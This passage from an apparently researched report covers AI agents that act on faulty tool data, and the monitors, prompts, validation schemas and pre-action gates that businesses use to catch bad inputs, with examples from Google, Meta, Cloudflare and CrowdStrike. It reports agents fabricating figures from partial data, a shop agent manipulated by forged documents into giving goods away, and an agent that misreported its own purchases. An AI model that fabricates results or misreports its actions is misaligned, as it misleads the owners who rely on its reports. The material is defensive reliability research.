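These faults can affect different tools, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only what the tool returned. The agent fabricated data in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. An agent can't mistake a refusal for sales data, so it has a reason to look elsewhere or report the problem, but half a sales table looks like a complete one. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it wouldn't have helped, because the test kept returning the same damaged data, but each task had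 another route to the answer.

"Fabrication" is too strong a word for some of these cases. An agent that correctly adds up the rows it received has not invented anything, even if missing rows make the total it gives its owner a third too low.

To reduce fabrication, the researchers added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code. The model checked for problems such as endless retries after an error. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked that the main figures appeared in a tool return and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

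The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took about 11 steps. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38% to 32%. The $32,000 total would pass the recalculation because it matches the rows the agent received. The supervising model also had no error message to react to, and the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs.

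### Wrong values in working shop systems

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, studied business tasks, which differ from factual questions and arithmetic. They took nine e-commerce workflows already running on a company's platform, stopped each at a chosen point, changed one value, and let a language model finish the task. To illustrate the kind of error they had in mind, they describe a tool that lists a customer's interest as "blockchain", although the customer mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens.

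The researchers tested ten models at 167 such points. The models completed 72–83% of tasks when given the correct value, 51–56% when given an explicit error message, and only 28–40% when given a plausible wrong value. They detected the wrong value in 21–34% of runs. Calling the original tool again returned correct data, which made the test easier.

Models often failed the task even after noticing the error. In runs where the model noticed the error, the success rate was 66% if it called the original tool again and 39% if it didn't. Some models retrieved the right data and then misused it; one agent, told to choose a single topic, merged two.

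A wrong value matters only if it changes what the business does. If a rule depends only on whether average watching time exceeds 60 seconds, a value of 77 instead of 64 makes no difference. But another language model judged that 87% of the wrong values would have changed the result, such as which product the system recommended. Wrong categories did more damage than most other errors, perhaps because a model would notice that a category such as "blockchain" is odd only if it considered the customer's other interests.

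*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a higher rate of noticing than Zhang, Lin and colleagues, partly because they counted an error as noticed only if the model also tried to do something about it. Over 1,920 trials, six models treated the failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. However, the models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the wrong value.

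### Do more capable models make fewer mistakes?

Larger models and those that reason before answering often adopt fewer false results, but the advantage depends on the tool. The table shows how often models adopted plausible errors in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 63.1% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
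| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 57.7% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2% | 28.6% | 58.0% |

Reasoning helped both Qwen models with every tool. Larger size helped GPT-OSS a lot with the sub-agent, slightly with search and not at all with code. A model that is good at a task can still miss errors in it. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet adopted 60% of the false results. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved about as many without a tool and adopted only 5% of the false results, but it adopted 68% with web search.

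Other experiments also give some evidence that reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the rate of correct answers hardly changed. However, the reasoning models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* noticed fewer errors than versions without reasoning, and although they changed their plans more often, they recovered no better.

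In the e-commerce test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept 52% of their normal success rate on average when a value was wrong, compared with 39% for the eight models with downloadable weights. A business that switches to a better model can therefore expect fewer of these errors, but should test it on its own tools. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

### Prompts, labels and training

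The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to the model. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The first was to compare each tool result with the model's own knowledge, the second was to check any conflict with another tool call, and the third was to tell the user about conflicts.

| Instruction | Adoption: search | Adoption: sub-agent | Adoption: code | Accuracy with correct search results |
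|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Comparing reduced adoption of wrong results the most with search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject correct information. When search results were correct, comparing lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 91% to 72%. Verifying did not have this effect on average, so it is the better default.

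The experiment probably understates what verification can do, because the tools' errors were consistent. A second search returned the same false answer, the sub-agent repeated the same summary, and the code executor altered every number by the same factor. A shop's agent could check the advertising tag against a separate source, such as the order database, but it would still have to act on any difference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a test in which the correct value was available, and told models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but did not complete more tasks.

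Telling a model to be honest helps only if it detects that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues used an instruction to report missing data and never make up a value. It cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system refused access to a file, but with partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

A warning alone may not be enough, because models tend to give a number anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after a warning about a suspect result. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. An owner who adds warnings to an agent's data should therefore also explicitly allow the agent to decline to answer.

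Reliability labels had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues labeled false search results as low or high reliability and told the models to take the label into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the "low" label, 74.9% with the "high" label, and 75.4% with no label. Without the instruction, the labels made no statistically significant difference. A search provider would also have to know which of its results to label "low".

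Further training gave mixed results on three models. Training on examples of successful runs made all three less accurate when search results were correct, and raised the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B adopted false results by 12 percentage points. Training on pairs of answers, one that adopted the false result and one that didn't, lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points, but only the largest reduction was clearly more than chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two, all by amounts that could be due to chance. These experiments were small (one used 327 pairs of answers), so they don't rule out better results with far more data.

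Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal calculations could almost perfectly tell correct code results from false ones, even in runs where the model had accepted the false result. The classifier may have been detecting how unusual the number looked, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model internally represented the result as false.

They then shifted the models' calculations further in the direction associated with false results. On 100 test problems, a small shift lowered the rate at which Qwen3-30B adopted false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when given false results from 23% to 29%. It still solved every problem when given correct results, but a shift four times as strong cut that accuracy to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, even the small shift lowered accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%, so an owner would have to tune the method separately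 for each model.

### Agents that run shops

Trials with real shops show what can happen when an agent believes a false statement, but not how often it happens. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run small shops in Anthropic's offices. Claudius set prices, found suppliers and took orders from staff over a messaging service. The false inputs came from customers' messages instead of faulty tools, but they entered the agent's context in much the same way.

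During a vote to name a second agent, which was to act as chief executive, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a similar machine. According to an account quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), one reporter told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which the reporter had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. In another incident, described in a To Vima article, a reporter supplied a forged company document and fake board minutes. Claudius passed the information to the chief executive agent,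 which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

The second agent was a weak safeguard partly because it used the same underlying model as Claudius and, Anthropic concluded, shared many of its blind spots. A fixed procedure worked better. When Anthropic's prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but its quotes were more realistic.

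*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, refused a request that journalists at *Fortune* had tried to make look official with a fake letter from a hotel. The report doesn't make clear whether Vendo recognised the forgery or objected to the request itself, since it had also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. But while handling dozens of requests at once, Vendo wrongly noted in its own records that it had bought items, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

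## Validating data before a model uses them

A business can catch some wrong values by testing its data before a bidding formula or a language model uses them. *Data validation* automates this by checking the data against either past data or a *schema*, a written list of the fields in a record, the type of data in each, and the ranges or values allowed.

### How Google checks a batch

*Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2018) describes the validation system that Google built for its own models. Hundreds of Google's product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day, according to *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019). Google built it partly because machine-learning software tends to keep running when its data are wrong, instead of stopping with an error.

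Data arrive in batches, such as a day's clicks and sales. The system computes statistics for each field in a new batch, such as how often the field is filled in and how often each value appears. It then compares the batch with the schema. In one example from Breck and colleagues, every record must have an "event" field containing exactly one value, either "click" or "conversion". If some records contain "impression" instead, the system alerts an engineer and suggests adding that value to the schema.

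The engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. If the business has just started recording impressions, the schema is out of date. If a programming mistake put impressions in the wrong table, accepting the suggestion would let the same fault through in every later batch.

A model can use thousands of fields, so the system drafts the first schema from existing data, and engineers edit it. The draft has to allow for change. If last month's orders ranged from $12 to $480 and the schema used those figures as limits, a genuine order for $500 would set off an alarm. Engineers also have to check for errors already in the data, because a draft based on corrupted data can include corrupted values as valid.

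The system also compares batches with each other, partly by measuring the largest change in any value's share of the records. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers paid by card yesterday, 30% by PayPal and 10% by invoice, and today the figures are 52%, 37% and 11%. The largest change is 8 percentage points, for cards, so an engineer who gets an alarm can start by checking card payments. Breck and colleagues preferred this measure to a chi-squared test, which raises too many false alarms on large datasets. With 10 million payments a day, a change from 60.0% to 60.1% would be statistically significant, although no one would need to act on it.

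An alarm can notify an engineer, or it can also block the batch. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe this tradeoff at Meta in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*. When Meta retrains its models, blocking too few batches puts broken models into use, while blocking too many leaves its models out of date.

### Comparing training data with live data

A model can also go wrong when different programs produce its training data and the data it receives in use. Suppose the program that prepares a shop's training data records the time since a customer's last visit in days, but the shop's website records it in hours. A schema that allows any number from 0 to 1,000 would accept both. The model would then treat a customer who last visited 24 hours ago like one who last visited 24 days ago.

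If records have identifiers, Google's system can check for such differences by comparing the training and live versions of the same record. Otherwise it compares the overall statistics of the two datasets. Neither comparison would reveal a tag that counts every sale twice if both datasets came from that tag.

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes two data faults that Google reported. In one, a program that recorded the age of web pages for search ranking switched from days to hours, so a 30-day-old page had an age of 720. In the other, fixing a single fault in an app recommender's data raised the app install rate by 2%.

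### Testing the model's code with made-up data

Engineers can also use the schema to test the program that trains the model. Google's system generates random records that satisfy the schema and trains a model on them for a few steps. This checks whether the program can handle every kind of record the schema allows.

For example, a program might take the logarithm of a number, which works only if the number is positive. If the schema allows zero, some of the random records will contain zero and the program will fail. The engineer can then correct the program or the schema before a real record causes the same failure, perhaps months later.

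### Amazon's unit tests for data

Programmers use *unit tests*, short programs that check whether a piece of software does what they expect. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues apply the same idea to data in *Deequ*, Amazon's open-source tool. Engineers write down what they assume about a dataset, and Deequ tests each assumption.

One example is a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. The engineer requires each trailer's length to be a whole number from 30 to 300 seconds. If someone changes the unit to milliseconds, a 150-second trailer's length becomes 150,000 and fails the check. A missing length that a program has replaced with zero also fails. The engineer's code can then stop the process and notify someone, and the business can set the bad data aside.

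Another test allows only film genres that were in the training data. A record with a new genre fails even if it is correct, which is useful because the model has learned nothing about that genre.

Google's system starts with a schema drafted from the data. In Deequ's example, an engineer writes rules based on what they already know. The rule about trailers works on the first day, before there is any history, but an engineer has to think of it. The two approaches overlap, since Google's engineers edit their schemas and Deequ can also suggest rules and set limits from past data.

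### A schema for the shop's sales

A shop might use this schema for its table of conversions.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Order number | In every record, with no repeats |
| Order value in dollars | In every record, from 1 to 2,000 |
| Product cost in dollars | In every record, from 0 to 2,000 |
| Type of sale | "Online" or "telephone" |
| Date of sale | Not in the future |
| Click identifier | In at least 90% of records |

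The next table applies it to the eight kinds of corrupted input described earlier.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing: the order value is empty | Caught |
| Duplicated: the tag sends the same order twice | Caught, because the order number repeats |
| Delayed: staff upload a telephone order a month late | Passes |
| Out of date: the value ignores a later refund | Passes |
| Wrong unit: an order for 6,000 yen appears as $6,000 | Caught, because the value is above 2,000 |
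| Wrong match: an abandoned basket's identifier appears as an order number | Passes |
| Plausible but false: every cost is 80% of the price | Passes |
| Faked: a bot submits a complete order | Passes |

The schema also misses some versions of the three faults it catches. An order for 1,500 yen, worth about $10, can be recorded as $1,500. If the tag creates a new order number each time it runs, duplicated orders look like separate ones. A sale that never reaches the table leaves no record to test.

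Comparing new data with past data can catch some of these errors. If 1,000 clicks a week normally produce about 20 sales, with a standard deviation of 4.4, a tag that doubles the count to 40 stands out. A tag that misses half the sales is harder to detect, because a count of 10 or fewer would occur by chance in about one week in a hundred. A larger shop would detect it much more easily, since with 10,000 clicks, a drop from 200 sales to 100 is about seven standard deviations.

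Comparing new data with past data can't detect a fault that has been there from the start, and it can miss one that grows slowly. If bots add 2% to the number of leads each day, no single day looks unusual, but the count doubles in five weeks.

### Choosing rules from past data

Writing rules by hand takes a long time for a company with thousands of data pipelines, the programs that collect and prepare data on a schedule. Tu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed a method that chooses the rules automatically. For example, if a table has had exactly 50 rows in every past run, one for each US state, a run with 10 rows is probably faulty. The pipeline's owner sets a limit on false alarms, such as 0.1% of correct runs, and the method tries to catch as many faults as it can within that limit.

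It first creates candidate rules, each of which is a statistic with an allowed range around its past average. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives a limit on the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate ≤ (standard deviation ÷ distance from average to limit)².

Suppose a column is 90% complete on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the allowed range is 85% to 95%, the false-alarm rate is at most (1 ÷ 5)² = 4%. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, the range would have to extend about 32 standard deviations on either side of the average. The rule would then accept any figure from 58% to 100%, so the column could lose a third of its values without triggering an alarm.

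For averages, counts and shares, the method instead assumes that the statistic follows a normal distribution. A range of 3.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean is then enough, which is 86.7% to 93.3% in this example. Real data may not fit this assumption, because weekends and holidays can cause larger swings, but the false-alarm rate stayed below the target in the tests.

Next, the method makes 60 damaged copies of the column, using ten kinds of fault, such as empty values, a change of unit or values from a neighbouring column. It records which copies each rule would catch. It then adds rules one at a time, each time choosing the rule that catches the most new faults relative to how much of the false-alarm limit it uses.

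For example, suppose the limit is 0.1%. Rule A catches 30 of the damaged copies and uses 0.05%. Rule B catches 20 and uses 0.04%, but A already catches 15 of them. Rule C catches 10 that A misses and uses 0.05%. The method chooses A first and then C, because C catches 10 more damaged copies for its 0.05%, while B catches only 5 more for its 0.04%.

If a statistic has a trend, as growing website traffic does, the method checks the change from one run to the next instead of the total. This prevents normal growth from triggering alarms, but a steadily growing fault could go undetected for the same reason.

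Tu and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, following each for 60 runs. They compared it with more than 20 others, and it had the best combination of few false alarms and many detected faults. Among the others, the Google and Amazon tools raised few false alarms but missed many faults. However, the researchers ran those tools with the recommended settings, and an engineer who knows the data could write better rules.

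The researchers tested for false alarms on real batches, and found no faults when they inspected a sample of 100 columns. The detection tests were less realistic. In one, the researchers replaced a batch with a similar column from elsewhere in the company. In the other, they added the same ten kinds of fault that the method uses to choose its rules, which gave it an advantage over its rivals. The method also caught all three real incidents that Microsoft's engineers supplied, including a 21-kilobyte file in a series where files were normally about 4 kilobytes. Three incidents are too few to estimate how many real faults it would catch.

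The method performed best with 28 days of history but worked fairly well with seven. Random changes to single digits were the hardest numerical errors to detect because they barely affect a column's statistics. The rules were short enough for an engineer to review, with a median of three conditions for a numerical column and two for a categorical column.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 checks a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That is one false alarm a day on average, or 30 a month. If one real fault occurs each month and the checks catch it 90% of the time, the share of alarms that are real is

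0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 30) = 3%.

An engineer would have to investigate about 34 alarms to find one fault, which would take 17 hours at half an hour per alarm. Engineers who keep finding nothing may stop investigating the alarms.

Blocking every batch that sets off an alarm could also stop the company from retraining its model on most days. If all 1,000 checks applied to the same daily batch and their false alarms were independent, at least one would go off on 63% of days when nothing was wrong.

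Wider limits trigger fewer false alarms but usually miss more faults. If the company widened its limits until each check had a 0.01% false-alarm rate, it would get three false alarms a month. About 23% of alarms would be real if the checks still caught 90% of faults, and about 17% if they caught only 60%.

Requiring two checks to agree can work better. If their false alarms are independent, both go off by mistake only once in a million days, so a thousand pairs would produce 0.03 false alarms a month. If each check independently caught 90% of faults, a pair would catch about 81%, so about 96% of alarms would be real. In practice, false alarms often coincide. For example, a holiday can make both a sales count and an order database look unusual. The company could at least treat all the alarms from one holiday as a single incident.

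The right level also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose training on a corrupt batch costs $1,000, while using yesterday's model for another day costs $20. If 3% of alarms are real, blocking a flagged batch avoids an average loss of $30, which justifies the $20 cost but might not justify paying an engineer to investigate each alarm. This calculation no longer holds if frequent alarms leave the model weeks out of date.

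### Grouping related fields at Meta

Shankar and colleagues saw the effects of false alarms at Meta, where an alarm went off whenever the share of records with a value in a given field fell by more than 30%. So many of the alarms were false that engineers silenced them. Some engineers improved the alarms by adjusting the limit by hand, but eventually gave up because it took too much work. Meta also used schema checks, which did not pick out the faults that harmed its models.

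Part of the problem was that many fields measured nearly the same thing. One field might record whether a person watched a video for one second, another for two seconds, and a third for five. A harmless change in viewing could set off an alarm in every one of these fields.

A method called GATE computes six statistics for each field every day, such as its average and the share of missing values. It measures how unusual each statistic is compared with the previous week. It then averages these scores across groups of related fields and compares the day's results with those of the most similar earlier days. It raises an alarm only if the day's results are far from even those.

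They tested it on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and containing at least 20,000 fields. They set each method's alarm to catch 90% of the bad days and measured what share of its alarms were real. On the first dataset, the best method's share was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method, which compares days without grouping the fields. On the second, it was 1.3 times as high. The second dataset left less room to improve because 44–59% of its days were bad, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count, so an alarm every day would have been right about half the time.

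The first dataset had a more ordinary failure rate of 17–33%, but it covered one month, so that is only about five to ten bad days. Shankar and colleagues also counted a day as bad if the model performed worse or clicks fell sharply. A real change in what people liked could cause either, so some of the "corrupted" days may have had accurate data.

Grouping also helped engineers find the cause of a fault. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 fields had performed badly for several days, and most of the fields had at least one unusual statistic. Many fields in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed the engineers to a sound-related bug.

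However, grouping fields can hide a fault in one of them. If one field in a group of 50 is ten standard deviations from normal, it raises the group's average deviation by only 0.2. Missing such a fault may be acceptable at Meta, where losing one field among 20,000 often makes little difference to a model. A shop whose agent depends on a single sales count should check that count separately.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

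Validation can also fail when the check works but the software handles the result badly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, uses a model to score each request for signs that it came from a bot. The model uses a file that lists its features. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines so that the model can respond quickly to new bots.

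Cloudflare (2025) explains how this file caused a major outage on November 18, 2025. Engineers had changed the database's permissions, which made a second set of tables visible to the query. The query selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicates, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

The software on Cloudflare's machines checked the number of features in a file and allowed at most 200, because it reserved a fixed amount of memory for them. But its programmers had not provided for a file that failed the check. The newer version of the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

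The fault was also hard to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack. About three hours after the outage began, they restored most traffic by sending out an earlier version of the file.

The software could have done the same automatically by keeping the last good file whenever a new one failed the check. A test for repeated features would also have caught the error before Cloudflare sent the file out. After the outage, the company said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users. It also planned to add switches to turn off features across the whole network and to review how its software handles errors.

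Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May 2026 that this repair programme was complete and that the company had safer ways to change its configuration. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage that February to one of the programme's own changes, which was meant to replace a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses from one of its services.

### The wrong schema at CrowdStrike

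CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on companies' computers, and it regularly sends those computers files of patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files crashed Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The file had passed validation because the schema used to check it was wrong.

The software compares each pattern with a list of input values. For one type of pattern, the schema specified 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first. Every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the program never needed the missing value.

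On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value for the 21st input. The company's validator approved the pattern because the schema allowed 21 inputs. But the program's list held fewer than 21 values, so the program read past the end of the list when it looked for the 21st, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike tested this type of pattern before releasing it, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. Google's method of generating random records from the schema would probably have exposed the mismatch, because some of the test patterns would have required a specific value in that field.

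CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and changed its build tools to check that the schema and the program match. It also made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mistake would no longer crash the computer. Engineers now test every new set of patterns in the program itself. Previously, they tested only the first set this way and relied on the validator for later ones.

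The company also began to release new patterns in stages, checking for problems on a small group of machines before sending them to more. Customers can choose when to receive them. Staged release would have limited the damage in July even if every other check had failed, but it delays protection against new attacks. Cloudflare faces the same trade-off with its bot file, which it updates every few minutes because bots change their methods quickly.

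### What practitioners say about data for agents

Language-model agents add new kinds of data to check. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, so the results may not represent businesses in general.

Some interviewees were concerned about the notes that an agent keeps and reuses in later tasks. One described a coding agent whose memory had been "infiltrated" and which responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Validating the original data would not have found this fault, because it was in the notes the agent had built up since. A schema could require each note to have a date and a source, which would help later checks on its age and origin, but it couldn't show whether the note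 was true. Only three interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, since their organisations were just starting to use agents. They said no one was responsible for checking it.

Some teams also use models to check data. An engineer gave the example of road markings that people had labelled in three-dimensional scans. An automatic script couldn't tell whether a marking was in the wrong place, and there were too many to check by hand. The team trained a model on the labels, then corrected mistakes among the labels that differed most from its predictions before the next round of training. This can find isolated mistakes. But if the labellers had placed every marking slightly too far to the left, the model would have learned to do the same, and the labels would have looked correct.

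Organisations often divided responsibility for data between teams. Each team could explain its own stage, but no one was responsible for the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Gopinath and colleagues suggest making someone responsible for the path from the original data to the model's decision.

Another participant, who worked with records of car crashes, said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records the data. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the most serious 10%, which the participant said included 95% of the fatal accidents. Comparing new batches with old ones would not reveal the gap, because the old batches also lack the most severe crashes.

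## Checking evidence at the moment of action

An out-of-date price can pass every test in a schema. If a supplier charged $4 for an item in March and charges $7 now, the old $4 record still has the right format, is well within the normal range and matches earlier batches. Only its age indicates a problem. Age is part of the record's *metadata*, which is information about the record such as its date, origin and version, while the $4 price is its *payload*.

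One remedy is a *pre-action gate*, a check that runs after an agent chooses an action and before the action takes effect. For example, the gate can check the age of the price an order is based on and stop the order if the price is too old.

### An order based on an old price

Suppose a shop sells an item for $10 and has to order stock before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Unsold items are worthless. If the shop orders *q* items at a cost of *c* dollars each,

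expected profit = (10 − *c*) × *q* − *q*² ÷ 20.

The first term is the profit if every item sells, and the second is the expected revenue lost on unsold items. Profit is highest when the shop orders 10 × (10 − *c*) items, which is 60 at a cost of $4 and 30 at a cost of $7.

An agent that sees the old cost of $4 orders 60 items and expects a profit of $180. But the supplier now charges $7, so the shop pays $420 for the stock. It sells an average of 42 items for $420, so its average profit is zero. An order for 30 would have made $45 on average. The shop will discover the mistake when the supplier's invoice arrives, but only after it has bought the stock.

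The average loss in this example is 5 × (error in the cost)², so an error of $1 costs the shop $5 and an error of $3 costs it $45.

### Testing language models on hidden faults

In *SARC-DQ* (DQ stands for data quality), Besanson (2026) gave language models a similar ordering task and the rule for choosing the best order. The models received each record's payload but not its metadata.

The study used eight types of fault, such as old prices, missing fields and changed units. For each faulty record, Besanson compared the model's order with the order it placed at the true price, under the same simulated demand. The difference in cost therefore measures the effect of the fault, not the model's skill or luck. An order counted as wrong if the fault made it at least 0.5% more expensive.

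The main test covered the four types of fault that Besanson expected to be invisible in the payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a wrong order in 60% of these cases. Claude Fable 5, which cost about 15 times as much to run, did so in 62%, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were similar. No model reported a data problem, and the models' answers expressed no more doubt about faulty records than about accurate ones.

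The 0.5% threshold is low, so some of these mistakes were small. At the highest threshold in the study's sensitivity check, the estimated rate was 33%.

A simple calculation predicted the error rates to within 1.5 percentage points on average by assuming that a model always places the best order for the price it sees. The models evidently followed the rule well, so whether an order was wrong depended almost entirely on the fault. The similar rates are less surprising given that no model, however capable, can tell from "$4" alone that the supplier has raised its price.

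### Why incompetence protected one agent

In a pilot, Besanson first gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task without the ordering rule. Its orders barely changed with the price, so an old price never led to a wrong order. Besanson calls this protection the "incompetence shield". With the rule, its orders followed the price closely, and an old price led to a wrong order 42% of the time.

The same thing would happen in the shop if its agent always ordered 50 items. At a true cost of $7, that agent makes $25 on average whatever cost it sees, so an old price does it no harm. The competent agent makes nothing when the price is old but $45 when it is accurate. In the pilot, the agent without the rule did $2,520 worse than the best possible orders on accurate data. A business that compares agents only by how much bad data harms them could choose the worse one.

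One pilot run also produced faulty data. Most replies ended before the model gave its order, so the software could score only 5 of 100 pairs. It still reported that the results supported the hypothesis. Besanson rejected the run and afterwards required at least 80 usable pairs.

### What the gate tests and how it responds

The gate in the study runs six tests on the records behind an action. It checks that each record is recent enough, has a known origin, fits the schema and has all its required fields. It also checks that each item has only one current master record and that sources agree within a set tolerance.

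If a record fails, the gate can block the action, reduce the agent's autonomy, refer the decision to a person, or substitute a value from a separate store of approved values. In the shop's case, it could replace the $4 with an approved $7, and the agent would then order 30 items. The gate never edits the original database, so engineers can still find the faulty record and its cause.

For every action it approves, the gate also keeps a list of the records the agent relied on. It identifies each record by a hash of its payload and metadata, so an investigator can tell which version the agent used.

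The gate is one part of the framework in Besanson's *SARC* (2026), which can run checks before, during or after an action and has a fourth component that refers cases to people. Rules that an agent must never break should be checked before or during the action, because a later check can only discover the violation. In a simulated purchasing task, no action broke these rules when the checks were perfect, and violations increased with the checks' error rate.

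### Faults the gate caught and missed

Besanson compared the gate with a checker that saw only payloads, using 100 faulty cases of each type.

| Fault | Caught by the payload-only checker | Caught by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed record format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Old record that a newer one has replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between sources | 100% | 100% |
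| Duplicate supplier records with conflicting terms | 0% | 0% |
| Changed unit | 0% | 0% |
| Unusual but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

The gate caught five of the eight types of bad input every time, but it would not have saved the business money overall. Losses were 4% higher with the gate than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Changed units caused 83% of the losses that a perfect check could have prevented, and the gate did not test for them.

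In the shop example, if a changed unit made the $7 cost appear as 70 cents, the agent would order 93 items and lose about $153 on average, which is $198 worse than ordering 30. Comparing each price with its past values would catch a change of that size.

The gate cut the average loss from out-of-date prices from $134 to about zero. But the 95% interval for the $134 loss ran from a gain of $32 to a loss of $305, so the size of the saving is very uncertain. Leaving changed units out of the calculation raised the overall recovery to 62%, still below the study's target of 80%.

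### Failed predictions and other limits

Besanson registered four predictions before the main runs. The models acted on hidden faults without comment, as predicted, but the other three predictions failed.

The payload-only checker missed changed formats, even though they are visible in the payload. It caught old records that newer ones had replaced, because it also received the new record, which contradicted the old one. Both results went against the prediction that the gate and the checker would do equally well on faults visible in the payload, and that the gate would do much better on the rest. Whether a check can detect a fault therefore depends partly on which other records it receives.

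Another prediction was that the gate would beat each alternative on both losses and false alarms. No method blocked an accurate record, so there were no false alarms to compare. One alternative cleaned the data beforehand using the true values, which gave it an unfair advantage. The last prediction was that the gate would recover at least 80% of the losses.

The study's only author also designed the gate. The study tested language models from one company on one task, with artificial faults. A second simulation, of promotional offers, used no language model. In it, the gate recovered all the losses from faults such as expired campaigns and missing customer consent, but the gate's checks were suited to those faults.

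The absence of false alarms may not hold in a real business, because an old price is often still correct. If a supplier changes a price every 200 days on average, with the same chance of a change each day, about 55% of 120-day-old prices are still correct. A gate that blocked every order based on a price that old would hold up many good orders. Asking the supplier for a current price would usually cost the business less.

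Metadata can also be missing or wrong. When Besanson degraded all the metadata, detection of the types of fault the gate was meant to cover fell from 83% to 67%. Detection of old prices fell the most, since the gate can't calculate a price's age without a date. A false date can be worse than a missing one. If a program copies the supplier's price list every night and stamps each price with that day's date, a price from March will always look new. The gate needs the date on which the supplier last confirmed the price.

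*StaleBench* (2026) found a similar limit in agents' stored notes. Date-based rules usually put the current fact first when the dates were clean, but they worked least well for the facts that changed most often. Even when the rules worked, the old version could remain in the agent's context and contradict the new one. Deleting the old version solved this if the notes had arrived in order and the system could recognise that both were about the same fact.

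### When a stronger model helps

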